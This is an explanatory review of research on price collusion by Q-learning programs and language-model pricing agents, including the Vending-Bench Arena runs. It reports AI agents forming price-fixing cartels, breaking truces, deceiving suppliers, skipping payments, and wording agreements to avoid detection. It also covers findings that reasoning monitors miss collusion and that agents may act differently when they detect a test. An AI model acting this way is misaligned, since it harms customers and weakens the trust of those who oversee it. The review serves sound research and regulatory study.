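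Prices still fall as the number of sellers rises from three to five, as Stigler's theory suggests. But other experiments do not always show this pattern. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), three agents of one type ended at a price of 0.26, while four of the same type reached the market's maximum price of 0.36 and stayed there. These were single runs, so they show only that a larger group can sometimes keep prices higher.

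### Markets with different models

Two sellers may also use different kinds of software. When Keppo and colleagues paired their language model with an already trained Q-learning program, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds and ended 2 per cent above the competitive level. When the program kept learning, prices ended 8 per cent above that level. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a similar mismatch between two learning programs, in which the faster learner exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

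In practice, competing sellers are more likely to use language models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to reason as little as possible. The agents played for 200 rounds and could see the previous 20. Lee ran every combination 20 times and measured profits over the last 50 rounds with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

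The table gives the average for each market in Lee. Where a model is paired with itself, it ran all four sellers. Otherwise, each model ran two.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

With the same instructions and the same market, Claude and Gemini sellers captured most of the monopoly gain, DeepSeek sellers about a quarter and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers made little money because their prices were too high, not because they competed. They charged $2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of $2.05, and many customers stopped buying. Four of the 20 Gemini markets similarly stayed at $3.00, the price every Gemini agent opens with. Each seller there earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable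 cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Customers in the GPT and Gemini markets were on average worse off than under a monopoly, so an authority that looked for collusive profits would miss some of the worst prices.

Mixing the models did not reliably lower profits. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Profits depended on which models were present. Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and Claude agents at $2.50. Both lowered their prices for the first 30 rounds or so and then almost stopped reacting, so the price stayed about where it was. Pairs of models that included Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. Markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers reached an index of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the DeepSeek-only and Gemini-only markets. GPT sellers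 never stopped adjusting, and only 11 of the 100 markets with GPT in them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

A market with one seller from each company had a profit index of just 0.02, and half of its runs ended near the competitive profit. This is Lee's best evidence that a variety of models can help customers. After correction for the number of comparisons, the result is significant on one statistical test but not on the main one, and none of the results for pairs of models is significant. Lee also used one prompt and the weakest models each company sells, and expects the ranking of models to change within months.

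Lee and Keppo's team compare mixed markets with different baselines, which is why they seem to disagree. Keppo and colleagues start with two ideal colluders and replace one with an agent that is worse at colluding, so the price is almost bound to fall. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the markets its members come from. By Lee's measure, mixing has almost no effect in Keppo and colleagues' patience experiment. Both sets of results fit the idea that a market's price depends on which agents are in it, and that variety itself has little effect. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who reused Lin's two-product market and found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

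### Who leads the price up and who profits

In Lee's mixed markets, the model that kept the price up usually earned less than the models that followed it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one seller from each company, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

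The slightly cheaper seller earns more because of the demand formula, but this doesn't explain why the more expensive seller keeps its price high. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after the first 30 rounds, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. In human markets, economists call this pattern price leadership, where one firm holds a high price and its followers sell more by charging a little less.

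Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions. The agent given the wording that produced higher prices charged more and earned less than its rival. But leading does not always reduce an agent's earnings. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the pair reached $1.78, almost the same price as two large models, but took more than twice as many rounds. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held its price steady early on while the smaller one experimented. Once the smaller model settled at $1.80 or more, the larger one moved to $1.75 and took the bigger share.

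Earning the highest profit is therefore poor evidence that a seller led the price increase. Lee makes the same point about assigning liability, since the firm that gained most may only have followed an increase led by the firm that gained least.

### Petrol stations and other real markets

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices as signs of adoption. Most of these changes fell around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not, for example because they expect better business, so the study relied on whether a brand's headquarters had adopted, which is less likely to reflect conditions at any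 one station.

Assad and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of their paper that stations with local competitors raised their margins after adopting the software, while stations without any did not. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the software only predicts demand better, because a station without competitors would benefit from better predictions too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one of them adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 working paper. That is a rise in the margin, not the pump price, so a station that made 8 cents a litre before would make about 10 cents afterwards.

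The pattern fits tacit collusion between programs, but the researchers could not inspect the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, also discuss hub-and-spoke coordination through the software's supplier.

Other field studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Brown and MacKay's result differs from the German one, where a single adopter made no difference. The mechanism they describe also differs, because a seller that can always respond first gives its slower rivals less reason to cut prices, even if no seller has learned to collude.

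More recently, Fish and colleagues report, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Higher markups could come from collusion or from software that is better at charging each customer what they will pay. None of these studies isolates the effect of language models. Airlines such as Delta have begun to use generative AI for some fares, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced much public data.

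## Testing whether high prices are enforced

Two petrol stations might both keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Or both might run software that adds the same large margin to cost and ignores the other station's price. Drivers pay the same in either case, but in the second a station could cut its price and win customers without starting a price war, so the stations are not colluding, even tacitly. Price records alone rarely show which case it is.

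### High prices without a threat

Sellers may set high prices because they use a fixed markup or because they misjudge demand. The GPT sellers in Lee's markets gave up profit by charging more than the monopoly price, which a cartel would have no reason to do.

High prices can also result from how a program learns. A Q-learning program updates only the table entry for the price it has just charged. If a low price does badly a few times, perhaps because the rival was experimenting, its entry drops and the program may rarely try that price again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations in which Asker and colleagues traced high prices to this way of updating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports that prices in their simulations fell to the competitive level when programs designed to maximize only current profit updated the entries for all prices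 every round.

Prices that move together also don't prove that sellers are enforcing high prices. In the software-subscription example, a seller that looks only at this month's profit should charge (24 + rival's price) / 4. If the rival cuts its price by $1, the seller's best reply is to cut by 25 cents. To find enforcement, an experimenter has to check whether the seller cuts by more than 25 cents.

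### Copying a market and forcing a price cut

To test whether high prices are enforced, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, save a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and make two copies. In one copy, they replace one agent's price for a single round, usually with a price 10 per cent lower. Both copies then continue with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine which of several possible answers a language model gives, so any difference between them comes from the price change.

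Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 in two copies of Calvano's market, and the first seller cuts its price to $1.63 in one copy. If the second seller charges $1.63 in the next round of that copy and $1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1. The response of a seller that only maximises current profit would be between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

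The price cut must also be unprofitable overall. With 100 buyers, each seller earns $32.82 a round when both charge $1.81. A seller that cuts its price earns $36.75, which is $3.93 more. If it then returns to $1.81 while its rival charges $1.63, it earns $23.00, which is $9.82 less than before the cut. Tran and Yu add up such gains and losses over the round of the cut and the next four to eight rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95.

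The two copies are not always identical before the price cut. When nobody deviated, 94 to 98 per cent of their answers matched for models that Tran and Yu ran themselves, but only 23 to 45 per cent matched for models reached through OpenAI's servers. This makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them.

The placebo is the same agent, instructed to maximise only the current round's profit, so it has no reason to punish a rival. If its prices or responses look the same as the ordinary agent's, the threat of punishment is probably not keeping prices up. Fish and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agents tended to charge more after their rival had charged more, as they would if they rewarded high prices and punished low ones. But a placebo agent running on the open model gpt-oss-20b showed the same tendency about twice as strongly, which undermines the use of this pattern as evidence of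 reward and punishment.

Tran and Yu also multiply every cost and price in the market by ten, as if the sellers had switched to a smaller currency unit. Only the units change, so sellers in an equilibrium should keep the same price index. If a seller always adds 50 cents to its cost, its index falls. With a cost of $1 it charges $1.50, an index of 0.06, but with a cost of $10 it charges $10.50, an index of −0.94. The test doesn't detect every fixed rule, however. A seller that always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both markets.

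Finally, they checked whether the test detects agents that do punish. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72, and the cut lost money. The check failed in a trading market where agents saw only the total of all orders, because agents told to punish reacted to random noise and did not respond clearly to real deviations. When agents cannot see what their rivals do, a finding of no punishment is therefore weak evidence of what the agents intend.

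### What agents learn from their training rivals

Q-learning programs pass the test in the pricing game. They answer a cut by 1.3 times its size, and the cut loses money.

Language models gave more varied results. Tran and Yu trained small ones by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more profit. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it did not respond to its rival. It also priced far above the monopoly price, and so earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit. They trained it against different rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent. The table gives the first training run of each kind, with the gain as a share of one round's competitive profit.

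| Rival in training | Price index with its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | −8% |
| A rival that repeats the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | +39% |
| A rival that cheats | 1.16 | 1.00 | −18% |

The model learned to charge 50 cents above its cost when it trained against a copy of itself. It held the monopoly price when it trained against the rival that copied its last price, because it learned that undercutting this rival wins customers for only one round. But this rival never cut its price first, and the model never learned how to respond to a cut. When Tran and Yu paired two models trained against this rival, both charged $2.00 and neither reacted when the other cut its price. The same happened in all three training runs.

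The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the rounds. The agent could stop the cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant charging well below the competitive price for one round, but it learned to copy the rival's last price instead. Two such agents also charged $2.00, and each matched the other's cut in full.

The last two pairs in the table earned almost the same, 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive profit, and hardly ever changed their prices. An authority with complete records of both markets could not have told the two pairs apart. Nobody trained the second pair to collude. Its agent had learned only to cope with a cheat, but it began to enforce a high price once it met a copy of itself, as could happen if two competing firms bought the same model.

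This enforcement is fragile. Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the cheating rival. In two cases, copies of the agent undercut each other until the high price was gone. In the other seven they kept it, and in four of those a 10 per cent cut lost money, though only narrowly in two. With only nine runs, the true share of all runs that end with a high price and an unprofitable 10 per cent cut could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. Small cuts were profitable even when the rival matched them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price and a slightly lower price earns both sellers more.

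In the three cases where the 10 per cent cut paid, the copies took turns charging the lower price. At $2.00 each seller earns $33.33 from 100 buyers. If one cuts to $1.80, it earns $42.14 and the other earns $23.67. If each then repeats the other's last price, they swap prices and earnings every round. Tran and Yu count nine rounds for these agents, after which the seller that cut first has gained about $4.50 by cutting. After ten rounds it has lost about $1.60, so when the result is this close, whether the cut pays can depend on how many rounds the experimenter counts.

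No language model learned on its own to respond to cheating with a price war, although in the main design this would have earned 5 per cent more than matching. Each agent tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, all four agents learned the strategy. However, three of them used it only in situations like those in which they had been made to use it, and not at the $2.00 price where they later settled. Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

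The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the rivals followed simple scripts. Larger models with longer training might find the price war, although untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried it no more often. The pricing game and the trading market are also highly simplified, so the results are better evidence of what training can produce than of how often real agents enforce prices.

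### Agents that have had no training in the market

Tran and Yu also tested nine language models that played the pricing game from a prompt alone. Most of their high prices depended on the currency unit. Qwen3-32B had a price index of 0.96, close to a perfect cartel, but this fell to 0.25 when all prices were ten times larger. Qwen3-32B followed its rival's price cuts slightly more than a seller maximising current profit would, but the same pattern appeared in its placebo test.

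Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising current profit. Its placebo response was 0.45. Yet only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, two settled low, in two prices were still falling when the session ended after 100 rounds, and in one the two sellers charged very different prices. Average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues got higher profits from the same model over 300 rounds, so some of Tran and Yu's sessions may have been too short.

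Tran and Yu rebuilt one of the two cartel-like sessions with the same prices, history and written plans, including a rule to match price cuts, but told the agents that only the current round counted. Under the original instructions, the rival had matched every cut in full. It now followed a cut by only 0.40, about what current profit alone would justify. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matched cuts for the sake of later profit, though it comes from four forced cuts in one session that Tran and Yu chose because of its prices.

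The profit test was less useful here because the forced cuts lost about as much money in the placebo session. This happened because the agent that cut its price also charged different prices afterwards. The conclusion about GPT-5.2 therefore depends on how far the rival cut its price. Tran and Yu did not test frontier models from other companies in the pricing game.

### Is collusion between Q-learning programs genuine?

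Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price war that followed a forced price cut as a punishment that sustains the high price. Economists have disputed this explanation ever since, though they mostly accept that prices in these simulations are high.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a 2023 paper in which Calvano and colleagues separated genuine collusion from spurious collusion, where prices are high because of how programs explore and learn. They classified their 2020 results as genuine because these price wars occurred and prices depended on the discount factor.

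Other studies found high prices that do not depend on punishment. Hansen and colleagues obtained them with algorithms that cannot punish. Banchio and Mantegazza described "spontaneous coupling", in which the errors of two programs that learn together become correlated and keep prices up. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning programs start a price war whether a rival cuts its price or raises it. Tran and Yu also found that, after a price rise, the rival cut its own price by 1.26 times the size of the rise. A human cartel would be unlikely to punish a member for charging too much, but the theory allows a rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price, so these reactions alone do not rule out genuine collusion.

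In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and then switched learning off. After that, the programs' fixed tables determined each combination of prices from the previous one. Each program had 15 possible prices, so the researchers could trace what happened from all 225 combinations. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, every starting combination led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. Prices in these cases would return there after any disturbance, so their recovery after a price war does not show that one program has stopped punishing the other.

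They also calculated whether cheating was profitable. A one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of the pairs, which agrees with Calvano's result and with Tran and Yu's. But a program that planned its whole sequence of prices around its rival's table could raise its discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs did not find these plans because they had stopped exploring. The average gain was still 10.4 per cent in five further pairs that were trained until their behaviour was as stable as Calvano had required.

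In repeated-game theory this is a serious failure, because an enforced price should make every deviation unprofitable. It matters less for predicting real markets, where no competitor would have a perfect copy of its rival's Q-table and the rival might keep learning. Tran and Yu's conclusion that Q-learning programs punish deviations holds for the brief price cuts they tested, but a patient and well-informed competitor could probably exploit the same programs.

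Learned punishment also worked poorly against unfamiliar opponents. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They then matched each program with an opponent that cooperated until it was first undercut and charged the competitive price from then on. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it. The programs had adapted to one partner rather than learning a general rule about cheating and punishment.

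In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. The Q-learning simulations also commit competitors to the same algorithm from the start. In the 2022 version of the paper, den Boer and colleagues saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The objection about timescales is strong against Q-learning but weaker against language models, which do not need the long training.

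### Traders that hold back their orders

Finance has a clear example of a quirk that looks like a cartel. In a standard model of trading, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and uses it to set the price. When an informed trader orders more, it profits on more units but moves the price against all the informed traders. A cartel of two would therefore order less than two competitors, and earn 12.5 per cent more.

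Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that Q-learning traders in such markets reach collusive profits in two ways, as Tran and Yu describe. When there is little random trading, the threat of aggressive trading by the others keeps each program from placing large orders. When there is more random trading, the programs avoid large orders because of what Dou, Goldstein and Ji call an over-pruning bias. Random orders make the profit on a large order especially variable. After a few unlucky results, a program stops placing large orders, so it never learns that they are profitable on average.

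When Tran and Yu repeated the noisy case, the traders' behaviour was 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour. A trader forced to deviate gained 23 per cent of a round's competitive profit, and its rivals did not react. Programs that ignored future profits held back even more, although the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. The effect disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for all possible orders, including those they had not placed.

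The low-noise case gives weaker support to the explanation based on threats. Rivals traded more aggressively after a deviation, clearly in three of five training runs. But the deviation still gained about 1 per cent of a round's competitive profit, so the response was too mild to deter it.

### Reading what agents write

An investigator might hope to find collusion in the reasoning that language models write out. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared this reasoning with behaviour for nine models in two-seller markets and for eight of them in three-seller markets. In the two-seller markets, they extracted the causes an agent mentioned, such as "the competitor's price affects mine", and checked them against statistical links in its prices and sales. They also counted how often the agent wrote about cooperating or competing, and compared this with how often it priced above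 or below its rival's last price.

Agents whose reasoning matched their behaviour were no less likely to earn collusive profits. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98 per cent of the monopoly gain. It wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, but described the causes of its prices poorly. GPT-5 captured 56 per cent and described the causes of its prices better than any other model. An inspector looking for agents that misdescribe their own pricing would have missed GPT-5.

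Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, and their results support this. In the paper's subtitle they make the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but they acknowledge that a regulator could identify coordination in the Claude models from the reasoning alone. They also measured collusion with a profit index, so they did not establish that any of these models would punish a price cut.

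Tran and Yu also found that agents that mention retaliation don't always retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its answers and did retaliate, but some open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs and did not. In the rebuilt session, a written rule to match price cuts had little effect once future profit no longer counted. A plan to punish rivals is a good reason to run a test, but an investigator still has to see what the agent does when a rival cuts its price.

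### Evidence an investigator could collect

Price records can show that customers pay too much, but to show that the high price is enforced, an investigator needs to know how sellers would respond to a price cut that may never have happened. With access to the software, the investigator could run Tran and Yu's test in a replica of the market. Without access, the investigator could compare similar markets in which one seller did cut its price, but this evidence is weaker because the markets may differ in other ways.

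A single 10 per cent cut for one round is too narrow a test. Some agents may punish only large or lasting cuts, and others may deter a brief cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. A forced price rise would show whether an agent reacts only to undercutting or to any price change. Testing the agent with unfamiliar partners would show whether its behaviour depends on the partner it trained with.

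The test result affects what a remedy should change. If an agent charges too much because of a fixed markup or a learning bias, its developer may be able to fix this by changing the prompt or training method. If it charges too much because rivals would punish a cut, correcting one seller's estimate of demand may achieve little. One sentence about the time horizon stopped GPT-5.2's matching, but a firm that profits from the high price has no incentive to add it. Lee and Park also warn that an agent may change its reasoning when it detects a test, so a clean result in a replica may not hold in the real market.

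## Agents that can message each other

In the experiments so far, pricing agents could only watch each other's prices. A seller that can send messages can propose a price, but it can still gain by undercutting that price.

### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche, a way of dividing the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

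Anthropic also ran the game without any direct channel. The agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because competition between sellers of identical products also pushes them all to the same price, just above the wholesale price. Three sellers that all charge 10.01 are competing about as hard as they can, unlike three that all charge 15. Anthropic does not report the prices, the number of runs or whether the agreed price floors held in later rounds. The result with the private channel is more convincing because the agents agreed in writing.

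Using the same model for every seller may have made agreement easier, since the copies will probably accept the same proposals, but it may not make the agreement last. Anthropic found that agents who could message each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all chose the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

### Messages do not always raise prices

In a double auction, sellers post the prices they will accept, buyers post the prices they will pay, and a trade happens when the two meet. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models as sellers and found that they colluded more when they could message each other directly. Regulatory oversight could reduce the collusion, but coordinated pricing could persist when the sellers were also under urgent pressure. The study used only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in fairly short auctions, so it is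 weak evidence on how much the choice of model matters.

Sellers often made less profit in the sessions where they colluded more. One likely reason is that sellers who ask too much lose trades. Suppose an item costs $80 to supply, and ten buyers would pay $90 but only five would pay $95. At $90 the sellers together earn 10 × $10 = $100, and at $95 they earn only 5 × $15 = $75. Messages can therefore help sellers agree on a price that earns them less than a lower one would.

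Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that messages were associated with lower prices, although their text gives a different impression. Both work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Their market has two sellers, each with a cost of $2 a unit. Each seller sells 1,400 units a round, minus 200 for every dollar of its own price, plus 100 for every dollar of its rival's price. The competitive price is $6, which earns each seller $3,200 a round, and the monopoly price is $8, which earns each $3,600.

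They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts in English and in Portuguese, and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in Portuguese. The table compares runs in which the prompt encouraged the agents to explore different prices. The profits are averages over both sellers.

| Model and language | Median prices without messages | Median prices with messages | Profit without messages | Profit with messages |
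|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 | $3,371 | $3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 | $3,557 | $2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 | $3,311 | $3,099 |

When they could message each other, all three pairs earned less than they would have at the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann conclude that prices rose above the competitive level in every scenario, but the Portuguese Gemini sellers mostly charged less than $6 when they could talk. The sales figures in the paper's appendix fit these low prices, so a misprint in the table is unlikely. Each row of the table compares only one run with messages and one without, chosen as representative, and another pair of runs could give different results.

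The agents' messages resemble a cartel's. In round 17 of the English Gemini run, one agent asked whether the other had considered price collusion. They then discussed raising prices by 5 to 10 cents a round, with increases of up to 15 cents allowed if the seller explained them in the next round. Later, one agent warned that sharing price information might count as collusion and asked for alternatives "without raising any red flags".

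Yet in the exchanges that Neves and Bussmann quote, the agents never name the price they want to reach or say what will happen to a seller that breaks the agreement. Two sellers raising their prices by 5 to 10 cents a round also need 20 to 40 rounds to add $2, and in these runs prices took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive level. An investigator who read only the messages would have expected much higher prices than these sellers charged.

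### Cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, lets agents message each other in a more realistic market. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They find suppliers, order stock, set prices, answer customers and email each other.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organised a cartel there. According to the website Claude World, it recruited all three of its rivals. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and Futurism quotes the model as writing "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent these same rivals to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they ran short.

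Later models did not improve steadily. In May, Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5 followed in June and was the only model to propose price collusion in the five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

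Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. The number of emails does not fully explain the gap, because after Andon Labs adjusted for it, Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

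Fable 5 colluded even though it could recognize collusion as wrong. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Despite its cartels, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

In July, Andon Labs ran the Arena six times with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six runs. It tried to divide the market by product type, and it agreed on minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts do not show how likely each model was to keep a promise, because a model that enters more agreements has more to break.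 The technology site TechFeed describes one case in which Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and did not mention it for a week, while Kimi faced low prices from both rivals.

Some press reports link these cartels to a record that Opus 5 set in a different test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for instance, presents a balance of $11,182 as the result of a year of competition in which the model broke agreements with rivals. That figure is the average of five runs of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test with no rival agents to collude with. GPT-6 Astra has since passed it with $15,515. TechRepublic reports that Sol, not Opus 5, won the Arena, even though Sol paid customers $655 across the six runs and Opus 5 paid them $8.54.

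In the most recent round, however, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four games between these models, although all three deceived their suppliers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because models that collude in half of their games would still go four games without colluding one time in 16. Fable 5 also behaved worse than the earlier Opus 4.8, so the next models may not behave as well as these three.

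### An agreement at $2.15

One agreement from the July round shows why such deals are easy to make but hard to keep. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus matched the $2.14 price the next day.

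Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine, or split evenly when prices are equal. The figure of 90 is invented, but Opus's lost sales suggest that customers did react this strongly to price. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If only Sol cuts its price to $2.14, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 on the first day, which is $38.10 more. Once both rivals match the cut, each seller earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 a day.

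Matching therefore costs Sol only 30 cents a day compared with the original agreement, and that loss would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. Over a simulated year, the threat of matching deters undercutting only weakly early on and not at all in the last four months. Matching does little harm to a seller that has undercut by one cent, although Stigler thought punishment was easy because rivals can match a price cut.

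The rivals could punish Sol effectively by selling at cost, which is $1.50. Two days at that price would deprive Sol of $39 in profit, slightly more than it had gained. But they would earn nothing on those days, while each could make $19.20 a day by matching Sol's price. Opus chose to match, as did the language models that Tran and Yu trained.

Messages let sellers agree on a price. The three sellers could have charged many different prices, but one proposed $2.15 in a message, and the others could accept it in a sentence. They could also have agreed in advance that any price cut would lead to two days of selling at cost. Such a threat can keep the price high if the sellers believe it, but it is still only a message, and any seller who carries it out loses money.

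Messages can even weaken the threat of a price war. After cheating, Sol could apologise and suggest returning immediately to $2.15. All three sellers would earn more over the next two days by doing so than by fighting a price war. If Sol expects its rivals to forgive it, it has little reason not to cheat. Sellers who cannot talk would find it harder to call off a price war.

After Opus matched Sol's price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first. The management never intervened. TechRepublic reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply, which said that management might or might not act on it.

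Opus 5 had a more practical way to discipline its rivals. It started a wholesale business, offered them discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they didn't. This kind of arrangement could last longer than a promise between equals because the supplier can punish one disobedient customer by withdrawing its discount, without lowering its own retail prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June, when it wrote of locking a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

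The Arena's scoring also encourages cheating. According to TechRepublic, each model's task was to make more money than the others. A seller that cares only about its rank gains from an agreement only if it cheats while its rivals comply, because everyone's profit rises together when all of them comply. In the example, Sol is $57.60 ahead after the first day, and would still be $57.60 ahead if all three then sold at cost for a month. Firms usually care more about their own profit than about their rank, so agreements between their agents may last longer than those in the Arena.

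Customers hardly benefited when this agreement broke down, because a bottle at $2.14 is only a cent cheaper and still costs 64 cents more than the seller paid for it. If the drinks and machines were identical, full competition would bring the price close to $1.50. An authority that counted broken agreements as evidence of healthy competition would miss cases where prices stay high because nobody undercuts by much.

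### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation and writing to other AI agents, so their cartels arguably reveal little about real markets. People bluff at poker without lying to their customers, and a model may likewise see the vending simulation as a game where ruthless play is expected and harmless. Some of Fable 5's reasoning fits this view. It wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

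Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the results matter anyway. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* summarises his argument that people know when they are playing a video game, but it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. An agent that mistook a real market for a test might collude there.

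Fable 5's refusals are also hard to explain if it thought that nothing in the simulation mattered. It would lie and collude but not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Training may also have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing. Either explanation would give some reason to expect collusion outside the simulation too.

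Models that suspect a test may also behave better than usual, because they expect somebody to check. If the models' knowledge of the simulation is a reason to dismiss the July cartels, it is an equally good reason to doubt the September games in which no cartels formed. Behaviour also varies from one test to another. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A few days later, Andon Labs published results in which Opus 5 invented competing offers to get lower prices from suppliers.

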